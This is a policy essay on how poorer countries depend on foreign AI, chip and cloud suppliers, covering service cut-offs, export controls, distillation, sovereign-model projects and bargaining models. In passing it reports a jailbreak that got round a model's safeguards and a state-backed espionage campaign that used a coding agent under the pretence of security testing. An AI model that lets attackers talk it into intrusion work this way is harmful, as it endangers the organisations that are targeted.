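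How exposed health ministries become to their AI suppliers will depend partly on what they do with their staff. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, defines sovereignty for ministries of health as the ability "to choose, to leave, and to judge". He advises them to invest in their workforce and its local knowledge, which nobody can sell them. The ability to judge matters for dependence because a ministry that no longer employs anyone who can tell a good X-ray reading from a bad one cannot check its present supplier's work or test a replacement.

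### The cost of switching

Most AI models take in text and give back text, so a programmer can often switch an application to a different model in a day or two. Finding out whether the new model is good enough takes longer. A hospital, for example, would have to test it on its own cases and languages, rewrite instructions that it had tuned to the old model, and perhaps get approval from a regulator. If it had fine-tuned a model on the supplier's computers, it might have to redo the fine-tuning from scratch. AI agents that use the supplier's own tools are even harder to move.

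A dispute in India in July 2025 shows why access to data matters. Nayara Energy runs India's second-largest single-site refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Hydrocarbon Processing (2025) reports that Nayara told a Delhi court its employees could not open their official emails or the data they needed for daily work. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and was restricting Nayara's access to its own data.

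Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email in the meantime, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Nayara withdrew its petition, and the court left it free to seek relief again if the problem recurred, according to WorldECR (2025).

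Nayara could switch its email to Rediff almost at once, but Rediff could not restore Nayara's old messages. Keeping a second copy of important data is one of the cheapest ways for a country to reduce its dependence, on AI services as well as email. A cut-off can also originate outside both the customer's country and the supplier's. In this case, an American company suspended an Indian one because of a European law. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped to restore the service, but Microsoft has a lot of business to protect in India, and a lawsuit in a smaller market such as Malawi might not have had the same effect.

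#### Open weights and the computers to run them

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that switching will stay hard, because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. Sadki argues that developing countries can still achieve sovereignty over models, but that most cannot achieve it over hardware. A ministry could run a small model for its clinics on a few chips of its own, but a service for a whole country might need a data centre.

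Most countries would have to rent AI computing power from a foreign company. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the largest cloud companies keep their AI chips. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud chips for AI. Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres, according to data The New York Times published in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Figures for public clouds leave out chips that governments, universities and companies keep for themselves, so they somewhat understate the computing power countries could fall back on.

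In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú distinguish between where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that runs it and the nationality of the company that makes its chips. A data centre in Johannesburg might be subject to South African law, belong to an American cloud company and contain American-designed chips. If the American company left, South Africa might be able to keep the building and even the machines, but it would still need someone to run them and, after a few years, new chips.

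#### Competitors and falling prices

A country that loses an American service may be able to buy a Chinese one, or vice versa. Keohane and Nye made an older argument along these lines, which Farrell and Newman describe: global networks have several hubs, and inequalities between them tend to shrink as others fill the gaps. This seems roughly right for AI models, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers. It is less true of the most advanced chips. Mergers could also reduce the choice. Sadki worries that deals such as the chipmaker AMD's agreement in September 2026 to buy World Labs, an AI research company, for about $8.2 billion could make it harder for poor countries to keep control over the models they use.

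How much a country loses in a cut-off also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best available substitute is always about a year behind, a cut-off sets the country back by roughly a year of progress. That may hardly matter for reading chest X-rays, where last year's model may be good enough, but it could matter a lot for defending a bank's computers against attackers who may have this year's model. Falling prices make a substitute more affordable, but they also encourage a country to use AI for more tasks, so its total loss may grow even if the loss on each task shrinks.

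### Cutting off one country

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) says that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

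The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but said this order did not follow one. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios said at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

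The speed of the cut-off is alarming for a foreign government, but it is slightly reassuring that Washington could not shut out a hospital in Accra that evening without also shutting out one in Ohio. If the United States always had to harm American customers to cut off foreign ones, foreign customers would have some protection.

The protection is probably weak. Nationality is unusually hard to check, but a company generally knows where a customer pays its bills and which country it connects from. American AI companies already decline to serve China and Russia. A student in a blocked country might disguise her location, but a tax authority could hardly run a national system that way. A supplier can also shut everyone out and then choose whom to readmit. About a week before the general ban ended, the US government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Axios reports. The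 government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A list of approved customers can favour some countries over others without any formal ban.

### Whether a threat is believable

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's money. Most poor countries bring in little revenue, so their position is much like Bulgaria's in the 1930s. India is different because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. The supplier may be hurt more by the reaction of its other customers, who can see what happened and wonder whether they are next.

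The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague drew that conclusion from a dispute over one email account. In February 2025, President Trump issued an order accusing the court of illegitimate actions against the United States and Israel, and imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The disagreement is over who disconnected Khan. Microsoft agrees that he lost his account and that it was in contact with the court throughout. It maintains that the court itself decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

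The court then decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution, though the administration was reportedly considering it, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Microsoft was going to lose the court as a customer even if its account of the email was right. Keohane and Nye warn that a state that exploits another's vulnerability is likely to provoke counterstrategies of this kind.

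The Fable order had a similar effect on opinion. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe, as Brookings reports. In India, people proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year for domestic AI and called for wider use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Brookings also counts some 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. It is hard to know how much of this the cut-off caused, because governments had already started many of these projects and the Indian fund is only a proposal. A better test would be whether large customers move their work elsewhere over the next few years.

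The reputational damage also falls mainly on companies, while governments make the threats. An AI company that has spent years winning foreign customers has good reason to oppose a cut-off, but an official who wants a concession on some other matter may care much less about the company's sales. Keohane and Nye noticed the same tension in American grain sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The United States could use the trade as a bargaining tool only as long as groups with a stake in it did not control the policy. Large AI exports could therefore make an American threat less believable by giving powerful companies more to lose if it is carried out.

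Neither the Nayara case nor the Fable case was an attempt to force a policy on a foreign government. The ICC case comes closest to coercion, because the United States imposed the sanctions in response to what the court had done, but the target was a court official and the service was ordinary email. These cases are only weak evidence that threats over AI are rare, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and neither the government making it nor the one receiving it would have much reason to publicise it.

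A supplier can also apply pressure without cutting anyone off. *From consumers to code* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, suggests that countries that insist on European-style regulation of American AI may have to wait longer for new models or pay more for them. This would harm the supplier far less than a public ban. A ministry that received every new model six months late would find it hard to prove that the supplier meant the delay as a punishment.

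## How recipients turn access into capability of their own

The fear that sharing AI creates rivals is about three separate abilities: competing with the supplier's companies, training near-frontier models without the supplier's consent, and using AI in ways that threaten the supplier, such as espionage. A country can have any one of these without the other two.

Recipients need the least capability of their own to compete in markets. A company in Bengaluru could download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on rented chips and sell the service to Indian call centres for less than OpenAI charges. It would take customers from an American supplier without training a model itself. A government laboratory, however, could train a strong model for its own ministries without ever selling it.

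An attacker may not need a model of its own. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent while pretending to test security. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. China trains strong models, but a state that trains none could have tried the same thing.

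Withholding chips therefore makes training harder but does little to stop people from misusing a model they can already rent or download. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Anyone who can run K3 now has that ability, although running it takes a lot of hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

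### When capability and dependence rise together

| | Little rival capability | Substantial rival capability |
|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | A country whose officials use chatbots to draft letters and could stop tomorrow | China comes closest. Its companies train near-frontier models, and some of their chips are Chinese. |
| High dependence | A country that runs its clinics on a hosted foreign model and no longer employs anyone who could replace it | The United Arab Emirates, which trains models and builds very large data centres, mostly with American chips |

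The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its Technology Innovation Institute produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, and the company G42 has helped build several others. None of these is at the frontier, but few countries outside the United States and China have more experience building models. To get American chips, the UAE accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

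CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, lists a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 advanced NVIDIA chips. The cloud uses G42's infrastructure, but the American company Oracle runs it. Partners in such projects decide how to configure their AI systems and what rules apply to them. But the chips, the frontier models and the cloud remain largely under American control, as CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out.

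As a country's AI industry grows, it becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers in some ways and less in others. A country that earns $10 billion a year from AI running on imported chips would lose more if the chips stopped coming than one that earns nothing from AI. But engineers who can train models can also replace a foreign one quickly, so losing access to it matters less. The UAE is probably more exposed to a cut-off of chips than it was five years ago, and less exposed to a cut-off of models.

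Many other countries are making the same exchange. NVIDIA supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of all the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to avoid American clouds is still exposed to American technology at another layer.

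### From operating to designing

What a recipient learns depends on what it already knows. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's prior knowledge of related subjects largely determines its absorptive capacity, defined as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. The same seems true of countries. If OpenAI published its training methods tomorrow, engineers in Seoul who had already trained a large model could start using them within weeks. A ministry without such engineers might not be able to tell which parts were new. Help that achieves almost nothing in a country today could achieve a lot in five years if it has trained such engineers by then.

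South Korea is the classic example of a poor country that learned from foreign technology until it could compete with its suppliers. Research by Linsu Kim and Alice Amsden suggests a rough progression from operating foreign technology to adapting it and then designing new technology. Hyundai Motor began in the late 1960s by assembling Ford cars. In the mid-1970s it launched its own car, the Pony, with an Italian body design and a Japanese engine. Mitsubishi, which had supplied the core technology, became unwilling to share more in the 1980s. Hyundai then hired engineers with experience abroad, and in 1991 it launched its own engine.

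Kim (1998), in *Crisis construction and organizational learning*, divides absorptive capacity into prior knowledge and intensity of effort. Hyundai's managers increased the effort by setting deadlines that looked impossible. Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), gives more credit to the state, which offered companies cheap loans and protection but demanded results in return, especially exports. In both accounts, the generosity of foreign suppliers explains only a small part of what South Korea learned.

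#### India's national models

In AI, operating means running a finished model, adapting means fine-tuning one, and designing means training one from scratch. The Indian company Sarvam AI went from adapting to designing in about a year. In 2025 it released Sarvam M, built on the French open-weight model Mistral Small. In early 2026 it released two models trained from scratch, the larger with about 105 billion parameters. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both entirely in India, on compute from the government's IndiaAI Mission, and carried out every stage in-house.

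NVIDIA reports that its engineers helped Sarvam build the models, using NVIDIA's software libraries. That help makes the achievement less independent than it sounds, but a company can learn a lot by working beside its supplier's engineers, as Hyundai did.

In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model matched or beat most others of its size, but it did less well in independent tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), it scored 18 on a general index, up from 8 for Sarvam M, though it is more than four times as large. Four open-weight models of similar size scored between 22 and 33, including Mistral Small 4, a newer relative of the model Sarvam had adapted earlier, at 27. India would therefore probably have got a better model in 2026 by adapting a foreign one again, but starting from scratch gave it engineers who know how to train a large model and can try again at a larger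 scale.

According to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Sarvam now plans a model with more than a trillion parameters, priced at a fifth of what its global rivals charge. If the plan succeeds, Sarvam will be a market competitor whether or not the model is near the frontier. The company's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, has also warned Indians against depending on foreign AI (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

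In the same month as that warning, Sarvam was criticized for planning to host other developers' open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with preferential access to chips must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop, but they blame the policy environment more than Sarvam. Amsden's work raises a similar question about what a government should demand in return for its support. On dependence, the plan is less contradictory than it looks, because Sarvam's copies of the models would run in India.

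#### What fine-tuning teaches

Most governments have not tried to go as far as India. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries. About 40% of those that make models train them from scratch. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Most of the other projects that disclose their methods fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. Meta's Llama is the most common choice, but Egypt, Uganda and three other countries have used Alibaba's Qwen.

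Engineers who fine-tune a model learn to prepare data, test the model and run it reliably. They learn much less about the earlier decisions involved in training it, such as which mixture of data to use for a run that lasts months, or what to do when the run goes wrong. Kazakhstan tried to overcome this limit by building its national model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

Countries do not always move from adapting foreign models to designing their own, and those that do may later go back to adapting. In 2023 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released Jais, an Arabic and English model that they had trained from scratch with an American chip company. Two years later they built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on top of Alibaba's Qwen. They already knew how to train a model, but Qwen was a stronger starting point than anything they had.

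A weaker domestic model can still be worth having. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

People also carry knowledge between countries. An engineer who has worked at a frontier company knows which ideas failed, which is hard to learn from published papers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This may help countries such as India keep their researchers, but it also means fewer will come home with experience of frontier work.

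### Distillation

A developer with hosted access can also train its own model, the student, on the answers of the supplier's model, the teacher:

1. It collects a large number of questions.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by checking the arithmetic.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the teacher's answers more probable.

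The teacher's developer may have spent heavily on trial and error to get such good answers, while the student's developer pays only for the answers themselves. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000.

Distillation works only if the student model is already good enough to benefit from the examples and someone has the chips to train it. Sarvam's larger model learned from 12 trillion tokens in its main stage of training, 1,200 times as many as in this example, so distillation on the example's scale can refine a model but can't replace that stage. The developer also has to collect new answers whenever the leading models improve, and the supplier may find a way to block this.

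In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies took billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation.

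Some of the agencies' claims do not fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available before August of that year. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies a lot of time and money, but they already had the engineers and computers to make good use of it.

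### Why one input achieves little

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that training courses and national AI strategies cannot enable a country to train its own large models without the right hardware. *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets out a planning model for developing economies such as India. In this planning model, control over AI models depends on data and compute together, so a shortage of either limits the value of the other. It also includes absorptive capacity, a measure of how much each dollar of spending achieves.

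Suppose, for illustration, that a country's capability equals its chips multiplied by its engineers. A country with 10 units of chips and 1 of engineers has a capability of 10. Adding 10 units of chips would raise this to 20, but adding 10 of engineers would raise it to 110. The real relationship is messier, but a gift will generally add most to the capability of a country that already has the other things it needs. Giving chips to India, which has plenty of engineers, is therefore much more likely to create a competitor than giving the same chips to a country with hardly any.

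A small programme can still combine several inputs. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared AI computers. The university plans to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, at five or more institutions. Users will be able to train models as well as run them. This could give African researchers valuable experience, though they won't train a frontier model on these computers.

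### The cost of leading and the cost of following

The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI. The final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that went on the final runs for the models it released, and the rest went on experiments and other research.

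A cluster of 100,000 chips now costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. Part of that presumably pays for serving customers, but no low-income country could keep up with such spending, and very few middle-income countries could.

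Following the leaders costs much less than leading. Most of the research money goes into finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Training methods also improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 23 over three years. At that rate, a model that needed $78 million of compute in 2023, as GPT-4 did by one estimate, would need about $3.5 million in 2026, even if chip prices did not fall.

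South Korea's experience shows that a follower can train a large model with a modest number of chips. According to the CNAS index, a group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 NVIDIA chips. If we assume each chip cost $2.50 an hour, the run would have cost between $4.5 million and $6.7 million, which many middle-income countries could afford.

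Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model may be enough to win customers from a foreign supplier, especially in languages the supplier neglects.

### Selling compute instead of models

Countries with cheap electricity might hope to enter the AI business another way, by selling computing power to foreign customers. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, the cost of an hour's computing in each country depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre. A foreign buyer's cost also depends on network delays and how far the buyer trusts the country.

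Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing computing power and is priced globally, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Suppose, using invented prices, that an hour of computing costs $2.00 to produce in Kyrgyzstan and $2.30 in Germany. If a German bank's worries about Kyrgyz courts and data protection are equivalent to a 20% surcharge, it will treat the Kyrgyz hour as costing $2.40 and buy the German one. In Lokshin's model, such distrust eliminates nearly all of developing countries' potential to export computing power to rich countries.

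Expensive finance also raises the cost of computing. If a local operator's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than that of a large cloud company from a rich country, each chip-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments.

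Actual investment fits this conclusion. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, although their costs are only average. Institutions may not fully explain this, since India and Brazil also have large home markets that would attract data centres anyway. The trust penalty is also harder to measure than the price of electricity.

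For benefit-sharing, this suggests that a loan guarantee or a long-term contract from a trusted buyer might do more than a cheap power station to help a poor country sell compute. Even then, the country would mostly learn to run data centres and would still depend on imported chips.

### When suppliers refuse access

Refusing access reduces what a country can do now but gives it a stronger reason to build its own technology. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal from its GPS satellites, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the mere possibility of denial led even America's allies to do this. India's space agency likewise built its own engines after suppliers refused it rocket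 technology.

In AI, the main evidence comes from China, a very unusual case because it had a huge electronics industry, many AI researchers and a government that could subsidise chipmaking for years. In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

There is good evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of NVIDIA's H800s, a weakened chip that was designed to comply with the first rules and that the United States banned in 2023. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but went back to NVIDIA's after persistent technical problems. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American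 official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than NVIDIA. If distillation is as important to Chinese companies as the security agencies say, that also suggests they are short of compute, since one reason to use distillation is that it requires fewer chips.

The controls also seem to have sped up China's switch to domestic chips. Chinese AI companies previously had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, because NVIDIA's were faster and had better software. The controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win otherwise. In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang had a commercial interest in blaming the controls, and Beijing had also been discouraging companies from buying NVIDIA's chips.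 Some of the switch would have happened anyway, because China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before these controls.

In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival, and the two countries had exchanged the lead several times since early 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by MeriTalk. The controls clearly did not stop Chinese companies from building excellent models, but nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips. Chinese companies could also still use chips they had stockpiled, rented abroad or obtained through smugglers. Even when the overall gap is small, the gap on specific tasks can be large. When the British and American institutes set 41 tasks that involved attacking browser software, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them,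 while the most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 on average.

The controls have probably limited how much computing China can do more than they have limited the quality of its best models. They have probably also helped China become independent of American chips sooner. Because the shortage began quickly but a chip industry takes many years to build, the United States may already have had most of the benefit, while much of its loss of influence is still to come.

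A refusal would affect most developing countries very differently. If American companies stopped selling chips to Ghana, Ghana could not develop its own. It would lose capability and have to buy from China or do without. India is in between. It could not replace NVIDIA's chips for many years, but it has enough engineers and customers to make a serious attempt at replacing American models if companies withheld them.

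## How a recipient's incentives change as it catches up

An agreement that suits both sides when they sign it may stop suiting one of them a few years later. A recipient that has learned to run data centres or train models can ask for better terms than it could at the start, and it may decide that it would do better to compete. Researchers have studied renegotiation in foreign-owned mines, oilfields and factories, and the decision to compete mostly with mathematical models of technology races.

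### The obsolescing bargain

Before a mining company builds a mine, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so a government that wants the investment has to offer low taxes or other favours. Once the company has spent a billion dollars on shafts and railways, it cannot take them away, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, called this change the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

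*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two forces that shift bargaining power from a foreign company to its host country. The host can hold the company's investment hostage, and local firms learn enough to replace the company. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes Vernon's summary of the host's attitude after a few years: "What have you done for me lately?"

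Governments seized many foreign mines and oilfields in the early 1970s, but some companies protected themselves. The American copper company Kennecott had built up allies inside and outside Chile, and got nearly full compensation when Chile nationalised it in 1971. Anaconda, which had no such allies in the country, got nothing. The seizures also ended sooner than Vernon's theory suggests. Under the theory, hosts should have been getting steadily stronger by the mid-1970s, but according to Andersson, practically all countries gave up nationalisation within about five years from then.

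The theory fits manufacturing less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power shaped the outcomes, but it did not automatically pass to the host country over time. It could where the technology was mature and the local factory was not part of a global network. Where the technology kept changing and companies were integrating their factories worldwide, the company lost power very slowly and might even gain it. In Mexico, the government's position was strongest before foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted to enter its market. Afterwards the carmakers gained local suppliers and allies, and could always promise newer technology.

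### Which AI assets a host can hold hostage

A data centre in the recipient country is the AI asset most like a mine, because its owner cannot move the building or the grid connection, and the host government controls the permits and often the electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. A host government that could shut a similar centre for a year could make a serious threat against its owner.

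A country can have this leverage without any skill in AI. GZERO Media (2026) lists Mauritius and Trinidad and Tobago, which has natural gas and undersea cables, among the small countries that hope to host AI data centres. The stakes are higher in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that the centres planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could put some of America's important strategic assets in a volatile region.

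Threatening to seize the chips in a data centre gives a government little lasting leverage, because the chips lose value quickly. Suppose a centre holds $800 million of chips that lose a third of their value each year (both figures are invented). After four years they are worth about $158 million. A government that seized them would have some old chips and nobody willing to sell it new ones. Its leverage over the supplier is therefore greatest just after a delivery and shrinks until the next, whereas a copper mine can stay valuable for decades. The supplier can also decide whether to provide each replacement, much as manufacturers in Kobrin's study were protected by the flow of new technology.

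With hosted access, bargaining power tends to shift toward the supplier, because it invests little or nothing in the country while its customers reorganise their work around the service. A government with a large market, such as India's, can threaten to exclude the supplier, but as in Mexico, the threat is most believable before voters and companies rely on the product.

Open-weight models leave little to renegotiate, since the supplier cannot withdraw them and has no property in the country to lose. Trained engineers matter more because they are the local replacements in Vernon's theory, and they strengthen a government's bargaining position even if the foreign company owns nothing the government could seize.

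### A race between a leader and a laggard

Vernon's theory explains how a host and a company divide the gains from a project, but not when a host would try to overtake its supplier or what might persuade it not to. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, addresses this with a model of two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the gap is how many units ahead the leader is. Both want to be first to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but neither knows how many units that will take.

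Each period of the game has the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge.
3. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states.
4. If a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, the race ends. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser pays a cost in every later period.
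5. Otherwise, the state that is ahead may give some of its extra units to the other.

Ordinary knowledge is valuable too. If only one state holds a unit of it, that state gets the full benefit in every period, but if both hold it, they get half each.

Without a deal, the states race unless one falls so far behind that it gives up. They can instead agree that the laggard will do no research and that the leader will give it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, which keeps the gap the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on, a permanent punishment that game theorists call a grim trigger.

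Both sides can gain from the deal. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The deal also leads to fewer failures, because only one state experiments and it shares only what it has tested.

### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but this creates a commitment problem. Although a deal would benefit both sides now, both can see that one of them will later have a reason to break it.

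If the leader pays the laggard every year not to do research, the gap widens because the leader keeps making discoveries. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, and the leader then has no reason to continue them. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that plan and will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal can never begin. A single large payment does not help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

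Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard's threat to resume racing is equally strong after each discovery, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager found that cash payments can work if discoveries are rare, because it will take the leader a very long time to get safely ahead. In some cases only cash works. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

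They mention in a footnote that the leader could offer access to its technology instead of cash, for instance through an API, but they don't explain how this would work. Access seems to have the same weakness as cash. A country that only uses a hosted model learns little about building one, so the gap widens and the supplier has less reason to be generous over time. Distillation would slow that process somewhat.

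### A worked case

Stafford and Trager publish one case in detail. A state that does research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period, and each of the leader's discoveries has a 0.1 chance of being transformative AI. Under the deal, transformative AI therefore has a 0.04 chance of arriving in each period and takes 25 periods on average. Each state that does research causes failures that reduce both states' payoffs by an expected 0.25 a period. The winner gains 1 a period forever, and the other state loses 4. The discount factor is 0.95, so both states value a payoff next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

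Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period, all of which goes to the leader until it shares the unit, after which the two split the value equally. Sharing one unit therefore permanently moves 0.45 a period from the leader to the laggard. At this discount factor, that stream is worth 0.45 ÷ 0.05 = 9, nine times what a period's research costs.

The published results are that the laggard defects at a gap of 1, both sides cooperate at a gap of 2, and the leader defects at any gap of 3 or more. Solving the model's equations with these settings shows how close the decisions are:

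| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | Laggard defects |
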